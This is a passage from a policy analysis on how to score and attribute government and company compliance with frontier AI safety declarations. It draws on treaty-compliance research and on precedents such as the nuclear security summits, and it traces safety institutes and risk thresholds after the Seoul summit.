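The study of the White House commitments is closer to what a monitor needs, because Wang and colleagues built their rubric from the text the companies had signed. Companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The G20 members all had the same New Delhi score by the end, so the 30 narrow indicators used for companies showed more variation than the one broad sentence used for states.

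The researchers accepted only documents that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. If they found nothing sufficient, they gave a zero. They also released all 480 scores, each with a reason and a reference, which lets readers find errors. One is in the paper itself, where the average for protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) is 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the main text. Eleven of the 16 companies met none of the three indicators and three companies met two. The other two companies must have met one each, because they scored above zero but below the leaders:

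(3 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ (16 × 3) = 8 ÷ 48 ≈ 17%

So the abstract is right.

A second example is the Seoul Commitment Tracker, a civil society project. The sixteen companies that signed in Seoul had promised to publish their frameworks for severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the tracker found that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. On the Toronto scale this comes to (6 − 6) ÷ 16 = 0, or 50%.

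The G20 governments' 100% score does not show that they are twice as reliable as AI companies. The companies had promised a particular document by a particular date, so any failure would be visible. A published framework may also go unused, and a tracker that mainly checks publication will not show this.

The most helpful difference between scoring a state and scoring a company is that a democracy normally has to publish its laws before it can enforce them. If a scorer searches the official gazette and finds no rule protecting AI whistleblowers, there probably isn't one. A company's silence about its security is much harder to interpret. A state's silence about its budgets and staff falls between these two cases, and states can disclose as little about classified tests as any company.

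Parts of a government can also contradict each other. If a minister announces a rule that the finance ministry never funds, a scorer has to decide which of the two to believe. Language is another difficulty. The Toronto analysts used Google Translate for some of the Argentine government's pages, which is fine for finding an event but risky for deciding whether a statute covers contractors. A monitor of the Paris signatories would need readers of Arabic, Dutch, Finnish, French and Norwegian.

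### One country under two weightings

China did not sign the Paris Declaration, but a monitor needs some countries outside the declaration for comparison. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) collects many of the relevant documents. The marks below are an exercise based on that article. They show only whether a measure exists domestically: 1 for yes, 0.5 for partly, and a question mark where the article has no evidence.

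| Commitment | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Common framework | A standards committee and the national cyber response team published a safety framework that covers loss of control, but it is national and non-binding | 0.5 |
| Evaluation findings | A government-affiliated institute reported on tests of 15 code-writing models and rated two as high risk; there is no common format | 0.5 |
| Standards and oversight | Many public-facing models must pass a security assessment before release | 1 |
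| Large-scale damage | None in the article | ? |
| Incident reporting | Regulations require reports; official guidance defines ten types of incident and four levels of severity | 1 |
| Whistleblower channels | None in the article | ? |

The next step is to choose weights. Someone who cares most about state control over developers might give oversight and incident reporting a weight of 3 each and everything else a weight of 1. Someone who thinks safety depends on outsiders knowing what is happening might instead give the 3s to evaluation findings and whistleblowers. Both sets of weights add up to 10.

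With the control weights, and with zero for each question mark, China's total is:

(0.5 + 0.5 + 3 × 1 + 0 + 3 × 1 + 0) ÷ 10 = 70%

With the openness weights it is:

(0.5 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 3 × 0) ÷ 10 = 40%

A newspaper could use the same evidence to report truthfully either that China has most of what the declaration asks for or that it has less than half.

Missing data changes the result about as much. China has general laws on liability for harm, which an article on emergency preparedness had no reason to discuss, so scoring that item as zero is probably too harsh. The other common solution is to leave out the items marked with a question mark and divide by the total of the remaining weights, which is 8 in the first case and 6 in the second.

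| | Question marks count as zero | Question marks left out |
|---|---|---|
| Control weights | 70% | 88% |
| Openness weights | 40% | 67% |

Leaving missing information out of a government's average score rewards secrecy, because a government can raise its average by hiding its weakest area. If the state publishes its laws, it is better to look for the relevant statute. If the missing information is secret, the monitor can publish two averages, one that leaves the item out and one that scores it as zero.

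The full mark for oversight is also open to dispute. Zhang and colleagues write that China's rules mainly address harmful content and security rather than catastrophic risk. A scorer who interprets the commitment by its purpose could give 0.5, which would lower the four results to 55%, 69%, 35% and 58%. With these included, the possible totals range from 35% to 88%.

No choice of weights is neutral. Even giving equal weights means treating a whistleblower channel as being as important as a shared incident classification. This is another reason to publish the six results separately. If readers insist on one number, the monitor should fix the weights before scoring any government and show how much the number changes under another reasonable set.

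### Agreement between scorers

Two people should score every item independently, and the monitor should publish how often their scores matched before they discussed any differences. The monitor should also correct this rate for chance agreement, commonly done with Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance.

In the White House study the two scorers agreed on 75.6% of items. If each gave a point about 53% of the time, in line with the final average, they would have agreed on 50.2% by chance (0.533² + 0.467²). Kappa is then:

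(0.756 − 0.502) ÷ (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

On a widely used scale this is "moderate" agreement, one step below the "substantial" that the researchers claimed.

Correcting for chance agreement matters even more when nearly every government passes. If two analysts each gave +1 to 90% of G20 members at random, and 0 to the rest, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A high agreement rate on a promise like the one from New Delhi would therefore be very weak evidence that the scoring is reliable.

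Scorers also make simple mistakes. In the text of the Kananaskis report, the average score for border management is +0.88, but in the table all eight members score +1. Such mistakes are hard to avoid in a 671-page report by volunteers. A monitor covering six commitments and a handful of countries can have someone check every number.

### Marks for publicity

Outside scoring favours governments that publicise their work. Argentina's record for New Delhi, for example, includes a seminar on web accessibility and AI, held ten days after the summit and already the third in its series. A ministry that hired five incident analysts without announcing it might leave no evidence for a scorer to find.

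The same problem occurs with companies. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but Zhang and colleagues note that it didn't disclose the evaluations. A rubric that accepts only published evidence gives DeepSeek no credit for those tests, though it might give a point to a rival that published only a general statement about its commitment to rigorous testing. Apple's 13% may partly reflect the same effect, but Apple also signed late, in July 2024, five months before the evidence window closed.

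Scorers can defend rewarding governments for publishing their work, because the public can't rely on work it knows nothing about, but they should then call the result a transparency score. To measure action instead, scorers can reduce the bias towards governments that publicise their work by giving no credit for speeches, seminars and press releases, and by starting from records that governments keep for reasons other than publicity. A job advertisement for an incident analyst is often better evidence than a minister's speech, since the ministry published it to fill a post.

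## Telling whether a pledge caused the action

Scorers can establish compliance, meaning that a government's conduct matches its promise. But they can't directly observe the promise's effect, which is the difference between what the government did and what it would have done without the promise.

A government can keep a pledge without changing what it does. France may largely have done so, because it already had a whistleblower law. A pledge can change what a government does even if the government breaks it. If an institute that had always kept its test results secret began publishing a third of the non-sensitive ones after its government pledged to publish them, the government would be in breach, but the pledge would probably have made a difference.

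Most of the research on this problem concerns treaties. Some of it carries over to voluntary pledges.

### Easy promises

In the early 1990s several scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, observed that states keep most of their treaties even though hardly anyone punishes violations. They concluded that punishment matters little and that advice, money and openness are better remedies for lapses. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that governments choose which treaties to make, and mostly choose ones that require little of them.

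They compare the mistake to that of a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. Her district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%, yet its orchestras play no more wrong notes than those in the next district. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

Downs and colleagues define a treaty's "depth of cooperation" as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so the researchers suggest estimating it from the situation at signing or the trend before signing. By this standard, many treaties that states have kept look shallow. The SALT II arms agreement let the American and Soviet arsenals grow by 50% to 70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting gases came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, which required them.

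A tariff example in the same article shows why harder promises need stronger enforcement. Two countries each tax the other's goods at 100%. Both would gain if both cut their tariffs, but each would gain more by cheating while the other complied. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefits of the deal. With the payoffs that Downs and colleagues chose, a threat to suspend the deal for two periods can sustain a 5% cut, but even a threat to end it permanently can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

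The historical evidence is less one-sided than the model. The START treaty cut nuclear warheads by 40% and had no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues discount it because the Soviet system that had built the weapons was collapsing. That is reasonable, but it also removes one of the best counterexamples to their argument. The Montreal Protocol became much stricter over time, with trade restrictions and a fund for poorer countries, so an easy first promise can lead to harder ones.

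They also concede that their argument fails if situations like the tariff example are rare. Among the six commitments in the Paris Declaration, oversight of developers may be such a situation, because a government could fear that strict testing would drive AI companies to a laxer country. But a country gains little by secretly using its own classification of incidents instead of the shared one, and a whistleblower channel mostly benefits the country that opens it. The lack of penalties is therefore a bigger problem for oversight than for these other two commitments.

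### Do treaties screen or constrain?

*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Von Stein, 2005) examines a promise using unusually good data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Members of the International Monetary Fund that accept Article VIII of its treaty promise not to restrict current payments, so that businesses can freely exchange currency to pay for ordinary imports. Countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26% of yearly observations (350 of 1,354), compared with 76% (1,326 of 1,746) for countries that had not.

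The 50-point gap is not strong evidence that the promise worked, because signing largely certified reforms that countries had already made. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they signed. The IMF generally pressed countries to remove restrictions and urged them to sign only after they had done so. This is a selection effect, the distortion that arises when the states that sign are those that would have acted anyway.

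An earlier study by Beth Simmons adjusted for measurable differences between countries, such as economic growth, and estimated the effect of signing at up to 27 points. Von Stein also tried to adjust for unmeasured differences, such as a government's determination to open its economy. She modelled the decision to sign together with the decision to restrict payments. If countries that signed more readily than their measurable traits predicted also restricted payments less than predicted, an unmeasured trait probably influenced both decisions.

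She found this pattern among signatories. When she allowed for it, the estimated effect of signing fell to 13 points in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, and to almost nothing after that. She estimated that selection accounted for 31% to 95% of the effect in the standard analysis, depending on how long ago the country had lifted its restrictions.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. If breaking the promise has serious consequences, governments that doubt they can keep it will stay out, and those that join will try harder to keep it. They also argued that governments may reform because they intend to sign, in which case the treaty caused some of the improvement that came before signing.

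Von Stein had already considered the point about early reform and doubted it. Signatories were more likely to restrict payments in later years than in the year they signed, which would be surprising if they were protecting a reputation. Countries that eventually signed had also behaved differently from the others long before signing.

The statistical part of the reply is stronger. Simmons and Hopkins ran von Stein's model without its correction for selection, and the first-year effect rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points. Most of the difference between her result and the earlier one therefore came from other choices, such as how each model handled the passage of time.

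They then compared each new signatory with a country that had not signed but had imposed restrictions just as often in the previous four years and was similar in wealth, trade and other respects. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 3.9 to 43.1 points.

This method has its own weakness: it assumes that no unmeasured difference remains between the matched countries. It also left out about a third of the signatories because they had no good match. In the matched sample that Simmons and Hopkins describe, the share of signatories with restrictions had barely fallen before signing, from 70.5% to 65.9%. The 24-point effect therefore comes from atypical signatories that had reformed little before they signed.

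Both sides accept that simply comparing signatories with non-signatories exaggerates the pledge's effect. Their best estimates for the first year or so range from about 10 to 24 points, and choosing between them depends largely on which assumption about unmeasured differences between the two groups seems less implausible.

### From treaties to declarations

The argument about easy promises applies at least as strongly to declarations, which are easier to sign than treaties and often use weaker verbs. High compliance with a declaration is therefore weak evidence that it changed what states did.

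Von Stein's screening mechanism applies only partly to the Paris Declaration, which has no entry test. The IMF, by contrast, checked countries' conduct before urging them to sign. States still choose whether to sign the Declaration, and five of the six states known to have signed it had already signed the September Call for Control. But a signature that is easy to give, like those in New Delhi, is weak evidence of a government's intentions.

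A declaration also constrains a government less than a treaty does. Simmons and Hopkins attribute a treaty's constraining effect to the political difficulty of ratifying it and the damage to a government's reputation if it breaks international law. A government that ignores a declaration risks some embarrassment, but only if somebody notices. Monitoring may therefore matter more for a declaration than for a treaty, because without it a government would face few consequences for ignoring the declaration.

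States probably also act early on frontier AI commitments, before they sign them. Leaders like to have something to announce at a summit, so ministries may finish a measure in the weeks before it. A monitor who counts only what happens after the signing would miss such measures.

### Looking for an effect

Recording a baseline is the easiest way to avoid crediting a pledge with changes it didn't cause, but the baseline's date matters. An analyst would attribute the whole fall from 70% to 31% to Article VIII if they measured from four years before signature, but none of it if they measured from the eve of signature. The monitor can record what existed both a year before the signing and on the day. Anything a government completed between those dates needs closer study, because it may be a response to the negotiations or a coincidence.

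Comparing signatories with non-signatories helps to rule out causes that affect everyone, such as a frightening incident or a new model. The countries compared should be as similar as possible. Finland and Sweden are a good pair because Sweden is on neither list of Paris signatories, and both countries apply the EU AI Act, so the Act can't easily explain a difference between them. But non-signatories may copy a declaration they did not sign, which would make its effect look smaller than it was.

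Timing can rule out some claims. If a minister introduces a 60-page bill a week after signing a declaration, officials must have started writing it before the signing. A bill introduced three years later could have many causes. Timing suggests most strongly that a pledge had an effect when a measure that had been stalled for years advances soon after the signing, with no election, scandal or court ruling to explain it.

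With only six certain signatories, the best evidence will probably come from tracing individual decisions through official papers. Researchers can compare successive drafts of a bill, budget requests, consultation papers and letters between ministries. They should look for evidence that would be surprising if the declaration had played no part. A mention of the declaration in a minister's speech is weak evidence, since officials cite any text that supports what they already want to do.

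Marenia's whistleblower bill could provide a better test. Suppose the October 2026 draft protected only employees, and in January 2027 the justice ministry objected to covering contractors, but the employment ministry answered that the prime minister had just promised channels for "employees and other relevant stakeholders". Suppose also that the next draft covered contractors. These documents would suggest that the declaration widened the bill, although the government would have passed some version of it anyway.

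This method depends on access to cabinet papers, which often stay closed for decades. Civil servants may also write memos that make a decision look more principled than it was. Researchers can check the papers against interviews with officials who opposed the measure, because those officials have little reason to give the declaration undeserved credit.

### A difference-in-differences example

Difference-in-differences is a common way to combine a baseline with a comparison group. The analyst measures the change among signatories and subtracts the change among non-signatories. In an invented example, 20 states sign a declaration that calls for mandatory reporting of AI incidents, and 20 similar states do not.

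| Group | States with a reporting law at signing | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 signatories | 6 (30%) | 14 (70%) | +40 points |
| 20 non-signatories | 2 (10%) | 6 (30%) | +20 points |

The estimated effect is:

(70 − 30) − (30 − 10) = 20 percentage points

This equals four extra laws among the 20 signatories. An analyst who looked only at the change among signatories, or only at the final gap between the groups, would get an estimate twice as large.

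The calculation is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the declaration. A researcher could help check this by looking up which governments already had a bill before parliament when the negotiations began.

| States without a law at signing | Number | Passed a law within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories with a bill pending | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Non-signatories with a bill pending | 5 | 4 (80%) |
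| Signatories with no bill | 4 | 0 |
| Non-signatories with no bill | 13 | 0 |

Pending bills passed at the same rate in states that signed the declaration and states that did not, and no state without a pending bill passed a law. The declaration therefore had no effect on which states legislated. The 20-point estimate of its effect arose because governments with a bill already in parliament found it easier to sign.

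In practice the researcher might not know about the bills. Extending the first table back several years can help, because signatories that were already pulling ahead would probably have continued to do so even without the pledge. Von Stein's figures for the years before signature are a real example of this pattern.

The sample is also small. Even without a selection effect, the 95% confidence interval around the 20-point estimate would run from roughly −8 to +48 points. With six signatories, one country changes the group's result by 17 points, and three of the six are EU members that share much of their AI law, so their results are not fully independent. The method will be little use for the Paris Declaration unless many more governments sign.

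### Reporting on torture

The UN Convention against Torture offers some of the best evidence that self-reporting can change conduct. States that join must report within a year and then every four years. A committee of ten independent experts questions each government's delegation in public and publishes recommendations, but it cannot impose penalties.

In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, Simmons and Creamer (2019) assembled data on states' reports and compared them with measures of how widespread torture was. They concluded that taking part in the reporting process reduced torture. They also found signs of how this happened. Campaign groups sent the committee their own "shadow reports", newspapers covered the reviews, and legislators took up the subject. On this account, the committee matters mainly because it gives people inside the country something they can use to press their government.

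Repetition probably helps, because the committee can ask in the next round what happened to its last recommendations. Officials who have to answer the same question every few years have a reason to collect the information. *The Proof Is in the Process* (2020), a later article by Creamer and Simmons, describes this kind of learning as one of four ways reporting may improve rights, along with changes in officials' attitudes, pressure from domestic groups and the development of law.

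However, the selection problem also applies to reporting. *Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015) found that whether parties to the convention submit their reports depends heavily on what neighbouring countries do, on the government's commitment to human rights and on its administrative capacity. A government that cares about preventing torture is therefore likely both to report and to reduce torture. Researchers can adjust for the factors they can measure, but von Stein's objection about unmeasured determination still applies.

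The evidence on domestic groups makes a causal effect more plausible, because it shows people using the reviews. It doesn't show that a voluntary declaration would work as well, because the duty to report is part of a treaty, and torture victims and their lawyers have strong reasons to take part. Frontier AI has no group quite like them, although organisations such as CeSIA in France could write shadow reports.

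### Grades for fighting human trafficking

Kelley and Simmons (2015), in *Politics by Number*, studied the US State Department's annual Trafficking in Persons Report. The department grades other countries on their efforts against human trafficking and puts some borderline cases on a watch list. The report covered 82 countries in its first edition in 2001 and more than 170 by 2010. This expansion let the researchers compare countries in the report with those not yet in it.

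Countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report covered them, and also when they were on the watch list. Kelley and Simmons attribute this to social pressure, because governments dislike being near the bottom of a public comparison.

Some of the pressure was material, because countries with the lowest grade can lose certain American aid, and a place on the watch list is a warning of that grade. The State Department also began with countries where it had evidence of a significant number of victims, so the early editions did not cover a random sample. Governments were also under pressure to adopt the same laws from a UN protocol adopted in 2000.

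The outcome is a law, and passing a law is usually easier than securing successful prosecutions. A ranking of AI policy might similarly persuade governments to create incident offices but not to staff them. Strong rankings also attract manipulation. The World Bank ended its influential Doing Business ranking in 2021 after investigators found that staff had altered some countries' data, including China's.

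The Toronto scores and the AI indices have no comparable power behind them. A group of volunteers can publish a low score for France, but it can't withhold aid, and few voters will hear about the score.

### The Nuclear Security Summits

The closest precedent for the AI summits is a series that Barack Obama started to keep terrorists from getting highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials for a nuclear bomb. Leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. In all, 53 countries took part.

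No treaty governed the nuclear security summits. Leaders agreed a joint communiqué each time, but they also brought specific national pledges, which diplomats called "house gifts". A government might promise to ship its uranium abroad, train guards or pass a law. From 2012, groups of states also made joint pledges, or "gift baskets". Governments wrote progress reports on what they had done. Outside groups also assessed the 2010 pledges, in *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Balza, 2012) and the US-Korea Institute's *2010 Nuclear Security Summit National Commitment Implementation* (2012). The second report relied mainly on open sources.

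| Who counted | Pledges covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two research groups, in April 2011 | National pledges from 2010 | About 60% complete after one year |
| The White House, in March 2016 | More than 260 from the first three summits | More than three-quarters implemented |
| Two non-governmental groups, in July 2018 | More than 935 from all four summits | Between 8 and 30 pledges per state, 18 on average |

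The 2011 figure comes from a summary by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and the 2016 figure comes from the White House's *Nuclear Security Summits* (2016). The White House was hosting the summit that month, so it had a strong incentive to choose a generous definition of "implemented".

*The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018) gives the largest total, 935 commitments. That is about 675 more than the White House counted. The last summit alone can hardly have produced the difference, so the two counts must rest on different definitions of a pledge, perhaps because one counts a joint pledge separately for every state that joined. It would be wrong to apply the White House's three-quarters figure to the 935. The Arms Control Association, which co-published the count, even called the 935 commitments "actions" in its press release, *New Report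 Assesses the Impact of the Nuclear Security Summits*.

These figures describe compliance, and the effect of the summits is harder to establish. According to Kutchesfahani and colleagues, the number of countries with material usable in weapons has fallen from more than 50 to 22, but the higher number is a historical peak, not the number in 2010. They also report that at least eight participating states eliminated their stocks during the summit years. Some of the eight would probably have done so without the summits, because American programmes to secure and remove such material began in the 1990s and expanded after the attacks of September 2001.

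Chile's case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a summit caused an action. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation listed Chile among the countries that had given up their highly enriched uranium since the first summit, but the main shipment left Chile in March 2010, a month before the summit. A strict monitor would give the summit no credit for the removal, but Simmons and Hopkins would ask whether officials had hurried because the summit was coming.

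The summits may also have helped bring a treaty amendment into force. The 2005 amendment extended an existing convention to cover the protection of nuclear material inside countries. Ratifications rose fivefold between 2009 and 2016, reaching the required 101 just before the last summit. Kees Nederlof, a retired ambassador who wrote a chapter of the 2018 report, sees this timing as a clear sign that the states invited to the summits had helped.

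A fivefold rise to 101 means that about 20 states had ratified by 2009 and about 81 did so afterwards. Even if all 53 participants were among those 81, at least 28 of the new ratifications came from countries that did not attend. Either the summits influenced those countries as well, or something else also encouraged states to ratify.

Some of the pledges were demanding, requiring governments to close facilities, replace technology and give up material that was expensive to produce. But the summits left out a difficult part of the subject. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* notes that they did not deal with the security of military nuclear material. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* (2016) found that serious gaps remained in the global system when the summits ended.

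### After the last nuclear summit

The leaders ended the series in 2016, partly because they were tired of it. They approved action plans for five international bodies, including the UN and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and their officials formed a contact group to keep the work going.

Laura Holgate, who had led the American preparations, wrote in the 2018 report that momentum had certainly slowed. Working-level officials often seemed to have forgotten their leaders' pledges. American diplomats had wanted governments to bring national pledges to the IAEA's ministerial meetings, but this mostly did not happen. She also blamed disputes over the agency's budget, resentment among countries that had not been invited, and Russian efforts to undermine anything that looked like a legacy of the summits.

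Holgate helped to run the process and might be expected to defend it, which makes her admission somewhat more credible. But she also worked for an organisation that campaigns for more action on nuclear security, and such organisations have a reason to warn of decline. Her account covers less than two years after the last summit.

Completed actions mostly lasted. Uranium that has left a country rarely comes back, and a law stays in force until parliament changes it. Thirty-six states had also pledged to write the IAEA's voluntary guidance into their national rules, which makes it binding at home. Work that needed attention every year suffered more. The whistleblower law in the Paris Declaration is like a uranium shipment in that a government only has to act once. Incident reporting and published evaluations need staff and money indefinitely, so a single summit is unlikely to secure them.

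### Whether the same conditions exist for frontier AI

Four conditions recur in these cases, although no study has isolated the contribution of each.

| Condition | Torture reporting | Trafficking grades | Nuclear summits | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Every four years, under a treaty | Every year | Four summits in six years, with progress reports | Frequent summits, but changing texts and no progress reports |
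| Publicity | Public questioning and published recommendations | Published grades | Public pledges and outside counts | Public declarations, but no official review |
| Domestic groups that use the results | Rights groups, lawyers and journalists | Campaigners and journalists | Mostly specialist organisations | A few safety groups and research centres |
| Money | Little | Possible loss of American aid | Foreign help with removing material and improving security | No common fund |

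Repeated meetings are the easiest condition to create. The nuclear summits brought largely the same governments together every two years, so a leader who promised something in Washington could expect to discuss it in Seoul. The AI summits have been more frequent, but their subjects and signatories have kept changing, so a government can sign a new text without anyone asking about the last one.

Money matters less for most of the Paris signatories than it did in nuclear security. Canada and Norway can afford an incident desk, so if they don't open one, it is probably because ministers have other priorities. A poorer signatory might well need help.

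The condition involving domestic groups is the most uncertain. These groups need specific information they can use in parliament or the press, and the declarations contain very little of it. A published questionnaire would help, particularly if it came out on a fixed date every year.

The nuclear pledges had another advantage that the table leaves out. Each government named its own action, and outsiders could often tell whether it had happened, for instance whether a shipment of uranium had left the country. The Swiss hosts could ask every government to bring one dated national pledge on frontier AI to Geneva in June 2027, and the British could ask for progress reports in Manchester that November. Governments would tend to offer measures that are easy to carry out, as they do in the Open Government Partnership. A monitor could reduce this problem by checking, before Geneva, which of the offered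 measures were already in a bill or a budget.

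## What governments did after signing the AI declarations

Governments have been signing declarations on frontier AI for only about three years, and several of their main measures began before any government had signed one. Each measure falls into one of three categories. A declaration caused a measure if documents show that the measure would not exist in that form without it. A declaration plausibly helped if the timing and content fit but something else could explain the measure equally well. A declaration is unrelated if the measure was already under way, or if an election, an incident or an older plan accounts for it. The few measures that a declaration clearly caused are international.

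### Safety institutes before and after Seoul

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government funded before it announced the Bletchley summit. In spring 2023 it set aside £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce, at first mainly to help Britain build and use AI, according to Ritchie and colleagues. In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, discussed existential risk with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In June he announced the summit, and his government turned the taskforce towards safety. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November. The declaration came too late to cause any of this, although the summit may have influenced when the institute was launched.

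The Bletchley Declaration did not mention AI safety institutes, but the Seoul Declaration, adopted six months later, supported creating them. The dates when its eleven parties set up institutes therefore offer a rough test of its influence. Five already had or had announced one: Britain, the United States, Japan, Canada and the EU, whose AI Office does similar work. Singapore gave the title to an existing research centre a day after the Seoul leaders' session, so it must have prepared the step beforehand. South Korea, France and Australia founded theirs later. In March 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) listed no institute for Germany or Italy. The Seoul Declaration could therefore have prompted at most three institutes.

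| Founder | Date | What existed already | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | November 2023 | A £100 million taskforce | Unrelated |
| United States | Announced during the Bletchley summit, November 2023 | A standards agency with AI staff | Plausibly helped |
| Japan | February 2024 | No dedicated body | Plausibly helped |
| EU (AI Office) | First half of 2024 | An AI Act that needed an enforcer | Unrelated |
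| Canada | Announced April 2024, opened November 2024 | Publicly funded research institutes | Plausibly helped |
| Singapore | May 2024 | A research centre founded in 2022 | Plausibly helped |
| South Korea | November 2024 | A state research institute with AI staff | Plausibly helped |
| France | January 2025 | The agencies that INESIA links | Plausibly helped |
| Australia | Early 2026 | No testing body | Plausibly helped |

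For the United States, Japan and Canada the grade refers to the Bletchley summit, since all three had acted before Seoul.

Another 17 countries joined only the ministerial statement at Seoul. India seems to be the only one of them that had announced an institute by March 2025, compared with eight of the eleven parties to the leaders' text. That gap is mostly a selection effect, because the leaders' group consisted of rich countries with strong AI research, and five of the eleven had acted before they adopted anything.

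Australia, one of the late founders, agreed to all three Seoul documents, including a statement of intent on safety science (Australian Department of Industry, 2024). Its institute opened about 20 months later. In between, a campaign called Australians for AI Safety published an open letter asking the government to deliver on its commitments by creating one. Campaigners against torture similarly use the UN committee's reviews to press their own governments with an international text. The letter shows that campaigners used the declaration, but not that ministers acted because of it.

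Governments budgeted very different amounts for their AI safety institutes. Canada set aside C$50 million over five years and Australia A$29.9 million. The American institute's annual budget is about one-eighth of the British institute's, according to Associated Press figures.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons and leave bias and free speech to others. In June 2025 the American commerce department, under a new president, turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A new name is poor evidence of a retreat from the Bletchley declaration. The British institute, for example, kept its funding and continued to test models.

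Access to those models is still mostly voluntary. The British and American institutes jointly tested versions of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024, under agreements that either company could have declined. The British institute had no legal power to demand the models if the companies had refused. Ritchie and colleagues quote Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praising the British institute for running large-scale tests as soon as it received a model, though Clark had some incentive to speak well of it.

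The network that joins these institutes is a clearer result. Leaders attached a statement of intent on safety science to the Seoul Declaration, and Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the two together. China Daily (2024) reported that the ten countries and the EU had agreed to launch an international network. The network first met in San Francisco that November. By then, Britain, the United States and Singapore had run the same tests on one of Meta's models and found that small differences in method could change the results. Later joint exercises covered models' behaviour in several languages and the testing of AI agents.

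A network with these members exists because governments wrote it into a summit text, so its grade is "caused". Some joint work would have happened anyway, since Britain and the United States had agreed in April 2024 to test models together.

### Two tasks with one deadline

Ministers at the AI Seoul Summit wanted two things finished before the French summit of February 2025, according to their *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). One was the independent scientific report on the safety of advanced AI that governments had commissioned at Bletchley. The other was a set of proposals on risk thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards.

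The scientific report came out in January 2025, with contributions from 33 countries by Scholefield and colleagues' count, but the shared thresholds did not appear. Both tasks had the same sponsors and deadline, so the difference is probably due to how governments organised them. The report had a chair, Yoshua Bengio, and a secretariat in the British institute, while nobody was in charge of the thresholds. Surveying the evidence is also easier than agreeing on a limit that might stop a company from releasing a product.

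Official publicity made the commitment sound firmer than it was. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared thresholds, and MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) repeated the claim in its headline. In the statement itself, ministers planned to collaborate "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration". A government that had sent a serious proposal to Paris would have met this commitment even if all the others had rejected the proposal.

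The OECD and the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, followed up by setting up working groups and asking for public comments, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But in January 2025 the Future Society, a policy organisation, and its partners were still urging the Paris participants to add concrete thresholds to the companies' promises. The governments in Paris only noted the earlier commitments.

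The situation has changed little since the deadline passed. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026) found no single authoritative set of thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) describes existing thresholds as industry-led. It gives the example of "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon, which doesn't specify how much help is too much.

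Companies have meanwhile set their own limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes their frameworks as mostly if-then commitments, in which a test result triggers a safeguard. NVIDIA, for instance, scores models from 1 to 5, and the score determines who must approve the risk assessment. The head of a business unit must approve it at level 4, and an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee, must approve it at level 5. Governments had hoped to agree on limits that depended less on each company's judgement.

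Before Seoul, two governments had already written numerical thresholds into their rules, but for computing power rather than risk. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and an American executive order set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. These thresholds serve as a first filter because computing power is easy to count and tends to rise with capability, but a model above them may be harmless. Even supporters of an international limit disagree about its level. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed differ ten-thousandfold in where they start regulating, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations.

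Measuring danger directly is harder still. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a biology knowledge test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be unable to help an amateur build a weapon. Ministers may therefore have promised something the science couldn't yet support. That would be a better excuse for the lack of an agreement than for the lack of any joint proposal.

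In September 2026 the signatories of the Call for Control asked for an institution that could convene states when models cross "capability thresholds". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the Call did not specify any thresholds. Nine of the 20 states on the first list of signatories had attended the Seoul summit 28 months earlier, where ministers planned to define such thresholds.

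### Where the laws came from

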